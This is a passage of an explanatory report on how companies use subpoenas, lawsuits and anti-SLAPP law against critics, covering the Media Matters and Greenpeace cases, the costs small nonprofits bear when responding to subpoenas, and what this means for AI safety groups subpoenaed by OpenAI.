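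Gopher Media appealed immediately, as defendants in the Ninth Circuit had been able to do since 2003. Eleven judges unanimously overruled the precedent that allowed this. They reasoned that an anti-SLAPP ruling is too closely tied to the merits to review separately, and that a defendant can still appeal after the final judgment. If Breyer had ruled for X under the new rule, CCDH might have had to go through discovery and a trial before appealing.

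The change also prevents some abuse. Gopher Media filed its motion more than two years after the counterclaims, close to trial, and its appeal delayed the case further. But a small nonprofit may have to settle if it cannot afford to litigate until a final judgment.

California's state courts still allow an immediate appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* suggests that plaintiffs who expect an anti-SLAPP motion may now prefer federal court. That option isn't always available, because federal courts can generally hear a case only if it involves a federal claim or parties from different states. X had both a federal hacking claim and a defendant based in Washington.

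### Berk v. Choy

The Supreme Court's decision in *Berk v. Choy* may end the use of anti-SLAPP motions in federal court. Delaware required patients who sued for medical malpractice to file a statement from a medical professional supporting their claim. In January 2026 the Court held that federal courts could not enforce this requirement. The federal rules require only a statement of the claim at the start of a case, so a state cannot also require evidence at that stage.

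*How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents* (Ehrlich, 2026) argues that the same reasoning applies to California's anti-SLAPP statute, which makes a plaintiff show before trial a probability of winning. Four of the eleven judges in *Gopher Media* had already written that the statute should not apply in federal court.

The best reply is that the Ninth Circuit has already removed much of the conflict between anti-SLAPP motions and the federal rules. When a defendant argues only that a claim is legally defective, judges there apply the ordinary motion-to-dismiss standard. Breyer used that standard for all four of X's claims, so X would probably have lost even without the anti-SLAPP statute. The main difference for CCDH would have been losing its right to recover fees. Gopher Media argued that this right could survive *Berk*, but its opponent replied that a fee rule cannot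 save a motion that conflicts with the federal rules.

The Supreme Court has twice declined to settle the matter. In June it declined to hear Gopher Media's appeal (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). On October 5 it also turned down *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026). Vockrodt and Brook (2026) had asked it directly in that case's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether and how state anti-SLAPP laws operate in federal court. These refusals do not endorse either side. California's statute still appears to be available in the Ninth Circuit, but a group there cannot be sure it will last.

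### Where critics have no such protection

By the end of 2025, about 38 states and Washington, DC had some form of anti-SLAPP law. Alabama, Michigan and Wisconsin were among the states without one. The laws differ in strength, and some cover only narrow kinds of speech, such as statements to government bodies.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, tried to reduce these differences with its Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA) in 2020. The act provides for an early motion to dismiss, a general freeze on discovery, an immediate appeal, and payment of a winning defendant's legal fees. More than ten states had adopted a version by the end of 2025, starting with Washington State in 2021. But adopted versions are still state law, so they face the same objections in federal court.

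Congress could remove those objections because it has authority over federal procedure. It has never passed an anti-SLAPP statute, although members have proposed several. Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a Republican, introduced one, the Free Speech Protection Act, in December 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave its members until May 7, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element and lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, require the plaintiff to provide security for costs, and penalize abuse. Member states can choose to extend it to purely domestic cases.

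The directive may also help European groups that American companies sue in the United States. A group based in the EU can ask its home courts for compensation if a non-EU company brings an abusive case against it elsewhere. The European Climate Foundation, which X sued in California, is based in The Hague. A foundation like it could use this remedy in a future case, but CCDH's British arm could not, because Britain has left the EU.

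### When companies use these laws

Anti-SLAPP laws protect large companies as well as small speakers. In September 2026 a California appeals court threw out a television producer's defamation suit against Warner Bros. Discovery and the makers of a documentary series about him, according to Law360's *'Quiet On Set' Makers Beat Producer's Libel Fight On Appeal*. This was a reasonable use of the statute because the series concerned a matter of public interest. But an AI developer could also use the statute against a nonprofit that sued over the developer's public statements. In a California court, an anti-SLAPP motion would freeze the nonprofit's discovery, and the nonprofit might have to pay the developer's legal fees if the motion succeeded.

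California's legislature concluded in 2003 that defendants were abusing the statute, and added section 425.17. Its *public-interest exemption* prevents a defendant from using the special motion when a plaintiff sues solely for the public's benefit. The plaintiff has to meet three conditions:

- It seeks no greater or different relief for itself than for the public, apart from legal fees, costs and penalties.
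- The case would enforce an important public right and bring a significant benefit to many people.
- Private enforcement is necessary and would cost the plaintiff far more than its own stake in the outcome justifies.

The California Supreme Court read "solely" strictly in *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club* (2008), in which some Sierra Club members had sued the club over its board elections. The court denied them the exemption because part of what they wanted would have helped their own side in those elections. A nonprofit that sued to make an AI developer publish its safety tests might qualify, but probably not if it also sought money for its own losses.

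Section 425.17 also exempts commercial speech. A company generally cannot use the special motion to defend factual claims it made to customers to sell its products. This exemption could apply to a suit over a chatbot's advertised safety, but it would not cover a company's testimony to a legislature. Neither exemption normally applies to lawsuits over journalism or films, so Warner Bros. Discovery could still have used the statute even if the producer had claimed to be suing on the public's behalf.

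Companies cannot use California's main anti-SLAPP statute against enforcement actions that the state attorney general brings in the name of the people of California, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16*. Defendants also cannot use it to collect fees from someone who sues under the state's open-meetings or public-records laws, so a group that sued for a state agency's emails with OpenAI would not risk having to pay those fees.

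These exemptions concern who can file the motion and who pays. They do not stop an AI company from demanding a nonprofit's documents once a case reaches discovery, which is a more serious problem for groups that bring lawsuits, as four did against AI developers in November 2026.

### Should the laws cover subpoenas?

Some lawmakers have extended anti-SLAPP protection to certain subpoenas. Washington, DC lets people file a *special motion to quash* a demand for identifying information if the underlying lawsuit arises from their advocacy. The judge must quash the demand unless the party that made it shows that the lawsuit is likely to succeed. The SPEAK FREE Act, a federal bill from 2015, included a similar motion but did not pass.

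Nathan Calvin lived in Washington when OpenAI subpoenaed him, but the anti-SLAPP law there would probably not have helped him even if federal courts applied it. OpenAI's counterclaims arose from Musk's takeover bid, not from anything Encode had published. The law protects identities, so it also would not have covered Encode's drafts or its messages about SB 53.

A broader law could let any non-party challenge a subpoena aimed at its advocacy. The sender would have to show why it needed the documents before the group had to search for them, and would pay the group's legal fees if it lost. The Ninth Circuit used a similar test in *Perry*, but this law would also address the expense of invoking it. OpenAI might have left SB 53 out of its requests if it had expected to pay for a hearing about them.

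The main objection is that such a law could obstruct legitimate fact-finding. Advocacy groups sometimes hold important evidence, as Right to Life of Idaho did when a court needed to know why legislators had passed an abortion law. Industry groups could use the law too. If a nonprofit sued an AI developer for misleading the public, the nonprofit might need records from a trade association that the developer funded, and the association could call its work advocacy and delay the case for months.

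Broad anti-SLAPP laws can cause trouble. Texas's original statute covered any "legal action", and litigants tried to use it against procedural steps such as motions for sanctions. In 2019 the legislature excluded procedural motions that do not add a new claim.

A narrower reform would leave the existing tests in place and make the sender of a subpoena pay a small non-party's fees whenever a judge found that the request went well beyond the issues in the case. OpenAI could still have asked Encode whether Musk funded it, but would have risked paying Encode's fees by asking for everything about SB 53. A state could adopt this rule for its own courts, but applying it to federal subpoenas like OpenAI's would take an act of Congress or an amendment to Rule 45.

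## What does it cost a small group to respond?

A nonprofit may spend only a few thousand dollars on a subpoena if it objects and the sender gives up. If it has to search all its files or fight in court, the bill can exceed a small group's annual income. Encode has a staff of three, and Nathan Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project has one employee and took in less than $75,000 the year before OpenAI subpoenaed it.

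None of the seven groups appears to have published what its response cost. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show about $4.4 million in legal and professional spending, but do not list subpoena costs separately. That total is more than 58 times the Midas Project's income.

### Where the time and money go

Court records from an older case are more detailed. A pharmacy and two pharmacists sued Washington State over rules that required them to dispense emergency contraception. They subpoenaed Legal Voice, a women's rights group that had lobbied for the rules and helped draft them. The subpoena sought 14 categories of documents, including internal messages, correspondence with other advocacy groups and information about members. Judge Ronald Leighton of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington reviewed the group's expenses in *Stormans Incorporated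 et al v. Selecky et al* (2015).

A group first needs a lawyer to read the subpoena, work out the deadline and write the objection. Legal Voice had lawyers on staff, but most small groups do not. Preserving records costs little money, but somebody has to check every email account, shared folder and messaging app, which for Tyler Johnston and Calvin included personal accounts.

Searching for documents takes longer. Legal Voice said its director of administration had spent 160 hours on it. Leighton considered this excessive and cut it by 20 percent to 128 hours, which is still more than three weeks of full-time work.

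Somebody then has to read what the search finds, decide whether each document falls within a request, and enter any privileged material in a log. Legal Voice's own lawyers spent about 120 hours on tasks like these.

Arguing over Legal Voice's documents cost far more than producing them. The group's outside lawyers claimed 308.9 hours before the appeal, and Leighton found that only about 11 of those went toward production. Most of the rest went to the court fight over what the group had to hand over, in which the two sides filed more than 50 briefs and supporting documents. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that a motion to quash OpenAI's subpoenas would cost the nonprofits as much as complying.

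### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any of the seven groups. Suppose a nonprofit's search turns up 12,000 emails and files, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour reads 50 of them an hour:

- 12,000 documents ÷ 50 per hour = 240 hours
- 240 hours × $300 = $72,000

Paying a lawyer to review all 12,000 documents would take almost all of the Midas Project's income for a year, before the cost of the search, the privilege log or any motions. A written objection that took the same lawyer ten hours would cost $3,000, and the lawyer could write it without reading all the documents. Encode sent an objection and had to do nothing more. But if the subpoena's sender goes to court and wins, the group still has to pay for the review.

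The hourly rate is realistic, and may be low for a law firm today. Legal Voice's outside lawyers charged an average of about $286 an hour before the appeal, and between $250 and $465 for work from 2012 to 2014. A group can save money by using its own staff. One of Legal Voice's staff lawyers cost it about $43 an hour, and at that rate the 240 hours would come to roughly $10,400. But the review would also take one person six weeks of work, and if Johnston did it himself, the Midas Project would do little else in that time.

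A reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour has 72 seconds for each, which is enough for a short email but not for a long policy memo. Lawyers can sometimes go much faster. *Cost-Shifting and Document Subpoena Compliance Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (O'Toole, 2017) describes a dispute in which the sender's lawyers reviewed 1,900 documents in one day, which would have taken one person 38 hours at 50 an hour. However, those lawyers were looking for useful evidence and did not have to protect anyone's privileges.

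The number of documents is the hardest part to predict because it depends on how far the group can narrow the requests. Legal Voice estimated that searching for, reviewing and printing everything would cost more than $100,000. After the judge limited production to six of the 14 categories and excluded internal messages, the work cost less than $17,000.

Responding to a subpoena can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Troutman's *Fresh Takes on Seeking Costs and Fees Under Rule 45* describes a company, Gyma, that asked for $72,778.20 after responding to one. Larger organizations can face higher costs. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites a wrongful-death case in which federal agencies put their compliance costs at $199,537.08.

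### What AI-assisted review changes

An AI model can sort thousands of emails quickly and pass on only those that seem relevant or privileged. Suppose that, in the example above, it picks out 1,500 documents for the lawyer, who also checks a random sample of 500 that it rejected. At 50 documents an hour, the lawyer needs 40 hours instead of 240, and the bill falls from $72,000 to $12,000 plus the price of the software. These numbers are also invented, and the saving would be smaller if most of the group's files were relevant.

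The group would still have to tell the model what is sensitive. Without that information, a model can't identify an ordinary Gmail address as belonging to a former OpenAI employee who spoke in confidence. The group also has to decide which AI service to trust with its files. The Midas Project might reasonably hesitate to upload its interviews to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It could run an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers, but a one-person organization may not have the equipment or the time to set it up.

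Cheaper document review could also weaken a group's objection to a subpoena. A nonprofit facing a $72,000 bill has a good argument that the burden is undue. If AI cuts the cost to $12,000, a judge may be more willing to order production, even though the documents are just as sensitive.

### When the sender has to pay

*Cost-shifting* is a court order that makes the party demanding documents pay some or all of the recipient's expenses. Judges use it to meet their duty under Rule 45 to protect non-parties from significant expense.

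Legal Voice asked to be reimbursed for its costs, but Leighton refused, reasoning that production should not be "overly burdensome" because he had narrowed the request. The group appealed. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans, Inc* (2013), Judge A. Wallace Tashima wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Leighton had applied the wrong test. He should have asked only whether the expense was significant. If it was, he had to make the plaintiffs pay at least enough that the group's remaining share was not significant. By then, Legal Voice had put its expenses at roughly $20,000, and the appeals court had "no trouble" finding that significant. Tashima also cited a decision by the appeals court in Washington, DC, suggesting that $9,000 might be significant.

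Legal Voice also asked the court to sanction the plaintiffs for imposing an undue burden. These sanctions can include legal fees, but judges have more discretion over them. Leighton refused to impose them, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision. He had rejected eight of the plaintiffs' 14 requests, but Tashima wrote that an overbroad subpoena can result from normal advocacy. The plaintiffs had also asked again for internal messages after Leighton had denied that request. This may have been a sign of vexatious conduct, but his earlier orders had been somewhat ambiguous, so he did not have to find bad faith.

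The same reasoning would make it difficult for Encode to get sanctions against OpenAI. Showing that the request about SB 53 was too broad would not be enough, but Encode would have a better chance if it could prove that OpenAI had acted in bad faith or for an improper purpose, such as intimidation.

The case then went back to Leighton to work out the amount. He counted the legal work needed to produce documents, such as reviewing them and preparing a log, but excluded the cost of fighting the subpoena in his court.

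| Expense before the appeal | Legal Voice claimed | Leighton counted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside and staff lawyers | $99,993.50 | $9,365.51 |
| Director of administration's time | $5,943.00 | $4,754.40 |
| Paralegal | $1,955.69 | $1,955.69 |
| Printing and technology | $822.34 | $822.34 |
| **Total** | **$108,714.53** | **$16,897.94** |

Leighton decided that Legal Voice could cover $5,000 of this and awarded it the remaining $11,897.94. He considered the group's interest in the outcome, its ability to pay and the public importance of the case. Legal Voice had helped write the disputed rules, represented people who had joined the lawsuit, and received more than $700,000 in contributions in 2012. A judge might also decide that Encode had an interest in Musk's case, since it had filed a brief. But $5,000 would be much harder for the Midas Project to cover, because the same share of its income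 would be about $500.

The Ninth Circuit had separately ordered the plaintiffs to pay for the appeal, and Leighton set that amount at $103,867.88. Legal Voice had asked for nearly $260,000 and won $115,765.82 in total. Leighton blamed both sides for turning a dispute over $10,000 to $20,000 into one over more than $250,000.

### How a group can lose its claim to repayment

According to O'Toole, some courts make the requesting party pay production costs only when a judge has ordered production, so a group that cooperates voluntarily may have to pay its own expenses. A group that successfully refuses is not repaid under this rule either. If OpenAI never took Encode to court, there was no order that could make OpenAI pay, and Encode's lawyers had produced no documents to charge for.

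Keller and Heckman, a law firm, advises recipients to estimate the cost of responding first and ask the sender to agree to repay it. If the sender refuses, the recipient can ask a judge to shift the expense to the sender. The recipient should keep records either way. Many organizations fail to recover money they could have claimed because they have no process for handling subpoenas, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers.

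Judges may also refuse to repay a group for work they consider unnecessary. O'Toole describes a case in the federal court in Washington, DC, in which a law firm that had received a subpoena asked for more than $145,000 and got $1,100. The firm had fought hard before seriously trying to negotiate, and spent heavily on reviewing documents. Months later, it let the other side see the 1,900 disputed documents under a *clawback* agreement, which lets the owner take back privileged material. The other side's lawyers found the documents largely duplicative and stopped asking for them.

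In a Virginia case that O'Toole also discusses, a subpoenaed company turned down an offer to have outside lawyers do the review at no cost to it. The judge made the subpoena's senders pay only a third of the company's expenses.

The Midas Project would find it hard to accept a similar offer from OpenAI without exposing its sources. If it didn't explain this to the judge early, it might have to pay the cost of protecting them itself.

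### Why later repayment is not enough

Leighton first ordered Legal Voice to produce documents in October 2008 and didn't award it money until January 2015, more than six years later. A group with hundreds of thousands of dollars in annual donations can survive that wait. An organization with an annual income of $75,000 would use 23 percent of it if it spent $17,000 on a subpoena, and repayment several years later would not help it pay salaries in the meantime. It also may not be able to use all of its existing funds, because foundations often give grants for a particular project.

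An advance payment would solve more of the problem. The group could ask the sender to pay before the search begins, or ask the judge to make this a condition of production. But payment would not restore the time Encode's staff would have spent searching for documents while the California legislature was still debating SB 53.

### Does insurance cover a subpoena?

Whether insurance covers the cost of responding to a subpoena depends on the wording of the policy. Nonprofits often buy directors and officers insurance, which covers claims that the people running an organization did something wrong. The recipient of a non-party subpoena usually isn't accused of anything, so an insurer may say there is no claim to cover. Some policies include limited coverage for responding to subpoenas.

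*Media liability* insurance covers publishing risks, such as defamation suits, and sometimes pays to fight a demand for confidential sources. It would suit the Midas Project well. Lawyers' professional insurance often pays for help with subpoenas, but usually only those connected to their legal work. Ordinary general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage, normally does not cover the cost of responding to a subpoena. Policies tend to require prompt notice, so a group should tell its insurer about a subpoena before spending money on it.

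Johnston tried to get legal insurance after OpenAI subpoenaed him. He told Field that every insurer turned him down and that at least one mentioned the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore later reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that brokers had refused because of news coverage of the subpoena. No public report indicates that the Midas Project has since found insurance.

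Johnston's account is the only evidence for these refusals, and insurers might have been wary of a one-person watchdog anyway. A new policy would probably not have paid for the existing subpoena, because insurers normally exclude disputes an applicant already knows about. But the group would have lost protection against future subpoenas and lawsuits over its reports. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute spent $7,792 on insurance of all kinds in 2025.

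### Free lawyers and defense funds

Many law firms do some work *pro bono* (for free), as Encode's lawyers did. But a large firm may already represent OpenAI, or hope to, and conflict-of-interest rules can prevent it from helping. A nonprofit that starts looking only after a subpoena arrives may have less than two weeks to find a lawyer who can help.

Legal defense funds can pay a group's costs or connect it with free lawyers, and some employ their own lawyers, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Legal Defense Funds Protect Nonprofits Under Political Attack by Trump Administration*. LASST, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, set up such a fund for AI whistleblowers. AIWI's *LASST* says the fund offers grants and free legal advice to current and former AI workers and to supporters such as journalists and relatives. A former OpenAI employee who had spoken to the Midas Project might qualify,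 but the group itself might not unless the fund counted it as a supporter. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed the fund as inactive in April 2026, so it may no longer operate.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, started a legal team called Frontier Legal Defense in June 2026. According to its announcement, *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026), the team opposes concentrated power, government overreach and attempts by established companies to protect their position. A dominant AI company's subpoena to a critic could fit that description, but the announcement includes no offer to represent subpoenaed nonprofits or pay their bills.

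Other causes have more organized support. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Funders Step In to Help Nonprofits Facing Legal Threats Over DEI* (2026) describes several networks that find free lawyers for nonprofits worried about legal attacks on their racial equity work. One of them, the Nonprofit Legal Defense Network, began after President Trump's January 2025 order against diversity programs.

AI advocacy groups do not appear to have a dedicated fund of this kind. Even a small one could help if groups contacted it early. At the rates in the worked example, $100,000 would pay for 33 written objections but only one full document review.

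## What happens when companies sue their critics directly?

A company that sues a critic can seek damages as well as documents, and the critic can't end the case by sending a written objection. As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have sued an AI safety group over its advocacy. In other fields, X Corp. has spent three years suing Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the media, and the pipeline company Energy Transfer has won a $345 million judgment against Greenpeace.

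### What AI companies have done so far

In July 2025, OpenAI filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance rules. According to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, the company accused CANI of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk. CANI had supported a bill, presumably AB 501, that could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI about its funding before it filed the complaint, and before it subpoenaed Encode or the Midas Project.

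It is unclear what the commission did with the complaint. The commission can choose whether to investigate and can fine a group up to $5,000 per violation, far less than a company could seek in a lawsuit.

The complaint fitted OpenAI's stated purpose better than the subpoenas did. Ann O'Leary, who wrote it for the company, had said she wanted to know who funded OpenAI's critics, and lobbying laws exist partly so that the public can find out who pays for lobbying. The commission would also decide which records it needed, so OpenAI would not automatically see CANI's emails. But a small group may still need a lawyer to answer an investigator, and it has little chance of recovering the cost. California's anti-SLAPP statute protects complaints to government agencies, so CANI could have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees if it had sued over the complaint.

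The Decoder wrote that several groups had faced "subpoenas and complaints" from OpenAI, but did not describe any other complaint.

AI developers do sue individuals. In July 2026 xAI sued a user of its chatbot, Grok, over child sexual abuse material while facing lawsuits on the same subject, as Masnick and Bode noted on the blog Techdirt. That user was not a safety campaigner. In the best-known lawsuit between safety advocates and developers, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026. None of the companies had responded by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

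### X's lawsuits against Media Matters

In November 2023, Media Matters reported that X was placing ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers stopped buying ads. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued the group, its president Angelo Carusone, and its reporter Eric Hananoki later that month.

X objected mainly to how Media Matters had tested the site. Saleem, in *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, quotes the complaint, in which X alleged that the group had used a feed made up of extremist accounts and big advertisers. X said the group then scrolled and refreshed until the two appeared together, viewing 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. If that is right, the screenshots were real but ordinary users would rarely have seen anything like them. Media Matters called the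 lawsuit frivolous and said X wanted to bully its critics into silence.

X sued Media Matters for business disparagement rather than defamation, and for interference with its existing contracts and its future business. Under Texas law, business disparagement requires a false statement, malice and a financial loss, so X still had to show that the report was misleading. The interference claims also made Media Matters' intentions an issue, because X wanted to prove that the group had set out to drive advertisers away. X could therefore ask for documents about why the group had done the work and who had paid for it.

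X sued Media Matters in federal court in Texas, although X was then based in San Francisco and Media Matters is based in Washington, DC. The Verge (2023) pointed out that filing there protected X from the kind of anti-SLAPP motion the Center for Countering Digital Hate used against it in California.

In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the Media Matters case, ruling that X had properly stated its claims. He did not decide whether the report was misleading. By then X had been seeking the group's documents for months, and had first asked him to order their production in May.

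Media Matters tried to move the case to California, citing X's terms of service, which specify where users' disputes with the company are to be heard. In May 2025, O'Connor's court ruled that the group had waived any right to move it. In July, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ordered the court to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). In September, the Texas court again refused to transfer the case.

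Media Matters' delay in invoking X's terms of service also hurt it abroad. X's subsidiaries had sued the group in Ireland and Singapore over the same reporting, and a federal judge in California ordered X to stop pursuing those cases. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in December 2025. MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025) explains that Media Matters had fought the Irish case for more than a year before invoking the terms. A nonprofit sued by a technology company should therefore read its user agreement with that company in the first week.

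X's litigation has been costly for Media Matters, a nonprofit. Robertson reported in *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics* that the lawsuits had already led to layoffs by August 2024. By December 2025 Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The Texas court had scheduled a trial for April 2025 but was still handling discovery a year later. Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* that the group had to turn over its employee lists and information about its editorial process.

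Discovery has been a burden for X too. Media Matters has asked for Musk's messages and documents about his role in moderating content. When Media Matters tried to question him under oath, X said he knew nothing specific about the case and was "one of the busiest men on the planet", according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*.

### X's demand for every donor

X asked Media Matters for documents "sufficient to show" who all its donors were, where they lived, and when and how much they had given. OpenAI used much the same wording to request information about Encode's funders. X also wanted Media Matters' fundraising messages, the sources of funding for its work on X or Musk, and anything it had told donors about either.

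O'Connor at first recognized that the First Amendment might protect the requested documents, so he only told Media Matters to find them and list them in a privilege log by June 14, 2024. The group never searched for documents on two of the four requests because it thought they overlapped with the others. In September, O'Connor ruled that Media Matters had waived its privilege and ordered it to hand over everything.

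The Fifth Circuit put that order on hold in October 2024 in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America*. The judges called it "puzzling" that the group had defied an instruction that did not yet require it to disclose anything. They ruled that X's requests were probably disproportionate under Rule 26 and chose not to decide the First Amendment question in an emergency appeal.

X said it needed the donors' details to show the group's ties to Texas, learn how it had funded its conduct, and find out whether it was profiting from its criticism. The judges doubted that this required the name of every donor, "big or small", or anyone's home address. Disclosure could also expose donors to harassment. Musk had publicly said that X would pursue "anyone funding that organization", and O'Connor had declined to issue a protective order that both sides had agreed on. The judges did accept that some of the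 group's messages with donors could be relevant.

X had to show that Media Matters had ties to Texas only because X had sued there. A court generally can't hear a case against an out-of-state group with too little connection to the state, and donations from Texans might help show a sufficient connection. If X had sued in Washington, it would have had one less reason to ask where the donors lived.

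The Fifth Circuit's order was temporary, and a second panel of judges heard the full appeal on February 18, 2025. Courthouse News reported that the group's lawyer told the panel X could not cite any court order requiring similar disclosures. No final ruling on the appeal appears to be public. The 2024 opinion would still help an AI group that received a demand like OpenAI's. The judges thought X had asked for too much donor information even from an organization it was suing, while OpenAI sought such information from groups it had not accused of anything in court.

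### The government's investigations of Media Matters

Officials also joined the dispute. Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to Donald Trump, urged state attorneys general to investigate Media Matters, and those of Texas and Missouri did. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent the group a *civil investigative demand*, which is much like a subpoena but does not require a pending lawsuit. The ACLU of D.C., which supported Media Matters in court, says in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the agency asked about newsgathering, editorial decisions and finances, among other topics.

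The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had announced an investigation into censorship by technology platforms and boycotts by advertisers. If advertisers had illegally agreed among themselves to boycott X, a group that had urged them to leave might have had useful evidence. But Ferguson and others had also said publicly that they were targeting "progressives" and "leftists", which made it easier for Media Matters to argue that the agency was punishing it for its views.

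Federal courts in Washington blocked all three investigations. In May 2025, the appeals court there upheld the order against the Texas attorney general (Sullivan, 2025, *DC Circ. Keeps Block On Texas AG's Media Matters Probe*). That August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's investigation after finding that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus".

The FTC appealed, and its lawyer faced hostile questions at a hearing on April 13, 2026. Three days later the agency withdrew its demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC said it no longer needed the documents because it had settled with three advertising agencies. Media Matters accused the FTC of withdrawing the demand to avoid an adverse ruling. The FTC and Media Matters settled in early May. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised never to send it a similar demand and confirmed that the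 group was not the target of any investigation.

Media Matters stopped the FTC within about three months but has been unable to end X's lawsuit in three years. The First Amendment restricts officials directly, so a nonprofit can ask a court to stop an investigation that punishes it for speaking. The nonprofit has no equivalent claim against a private company that sues it.

An AI safety group could make the same argument if an attorney general demanded its files after it criticized a developer. It would need evidence of the attorney general's motive, and few officials discuss their motives as openly as the FTC's leaders did. The group would also have to pay for its own lawsuit, at least at first.

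### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Energy Transfer developed the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people, led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, protested its construction. The company blamed Greenpeace for much of the disruption and sued it in federal court under a racketeering law.

A federal judge dismissed that case in 2019. Conflict of Laws' *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* (2026) explains that the judge threw out the racketeering claims for good but left Energy Transfer free to bring its state-law claims elsewhere. A week later, the company filed them in state court in North Dakota, which had no anti-SLAPP law for Greenpeace to use. The case took almost six years to reach trial.

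Energy Transfer's claims against Greenpeace included defamation, trespass and interference with its business. A defamation claim alone would have required the company to connect its losses to particular false statements. The other claims allowed it to also seek damages for what protesters had done at the construction sites, if it could show that Greenpeace was responsible.

The trial lasted more than three weeks, and jurors heard from dozens of witnesses, including Greenpeace employees, Indigenous activists and police officers. In March 2025 they sided with Energy Transfer on most of its claims and awarded it about $667 million. They found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that damaged its reputation, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

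The verdict supports the company's view that the case was about more than harsh criticism. Inciting others to break the law and knowingly publishing falsehoods can both fall outside the First Amendment. Greenpeace says the verdict contradicts the credible evidence. Greenpeace (2026) also describes the case as an attempt to erase the Indigenous leadership of the protests.

Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. Greenpeace asked for a new trial, partly because it thought the jury pool in Morton County was biased. Many residents had bad memories of the protests, the local economy depended on the energy industry, and someone had mailed out material critical of the protesters before the trial. Greenpeace wanted the new trial held in Cass County, which includes Fargo, the state's largest city.

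Gion denied the request on November 2, 2026. He noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and he worried that another long trial would delay other cases in Fargo for years. He left Greenpeace's complaints about his legal rulings to the appeal. Greenpeace said it would take the case to the North Dakota Supreme Court, while Energy Transfer said the order confirmed a unanimous verdict. The company has won at trial, but the verdict and the final amount could still change.

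### Greenpeace's countersuit in Amsterdam

Energy Transfer sued three Greenpeace organizations, including Greenpeace International, a Dutch foundation. Shortly before the North Dakota trial, Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam, relying partly on the European Union's anti-SLAPP directive, including its remedy for abusive foreign lawsuits.

Energy Transfer asked Gion to stop the Dutch case, but he refused because he thought it raised different issues. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court overruled him four to one. Justice Jerod Tufte wrote for the majority that the Dutch case directly conflicted with what the jury had found, according to Beecher Local's *North Dakota Supreme Court sides with Energy Transfer in Greenpeace fight* (2026).

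The ruling did not stop the Dutch case completely. The Texas Lawbook reported that Greenpeace International could still seek compensation over the failed federal racketeering suit and over statements Energy Transfer allegedly made about it outside court. In August, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to drop any claim in Amsterdam that the North Dakota suit had no legal basis, and barred it from seeking money that would offset the verdict.

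The Amsterdam court held its first hearing in April 2026. *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that the case was still moving forward in June. A Dutch judge doesn't have to obey an order from North Dakota, but Greenpeace International does if it wants to avoid penalties there. A European AI group with American staff, donors or bank accounts could face the same difficulty. The group would be safer filing at home before an American jury has decided anything.

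### Could an AI company bring a similar lawsuit?

The Greenpeace case is most relevant to people who protest at a physical site. Members of Stop AI, a small protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. If protesters did the same at a data center under construction, the developer could sue for trespass and the cost of each day's delay, much as a pipeline company can.

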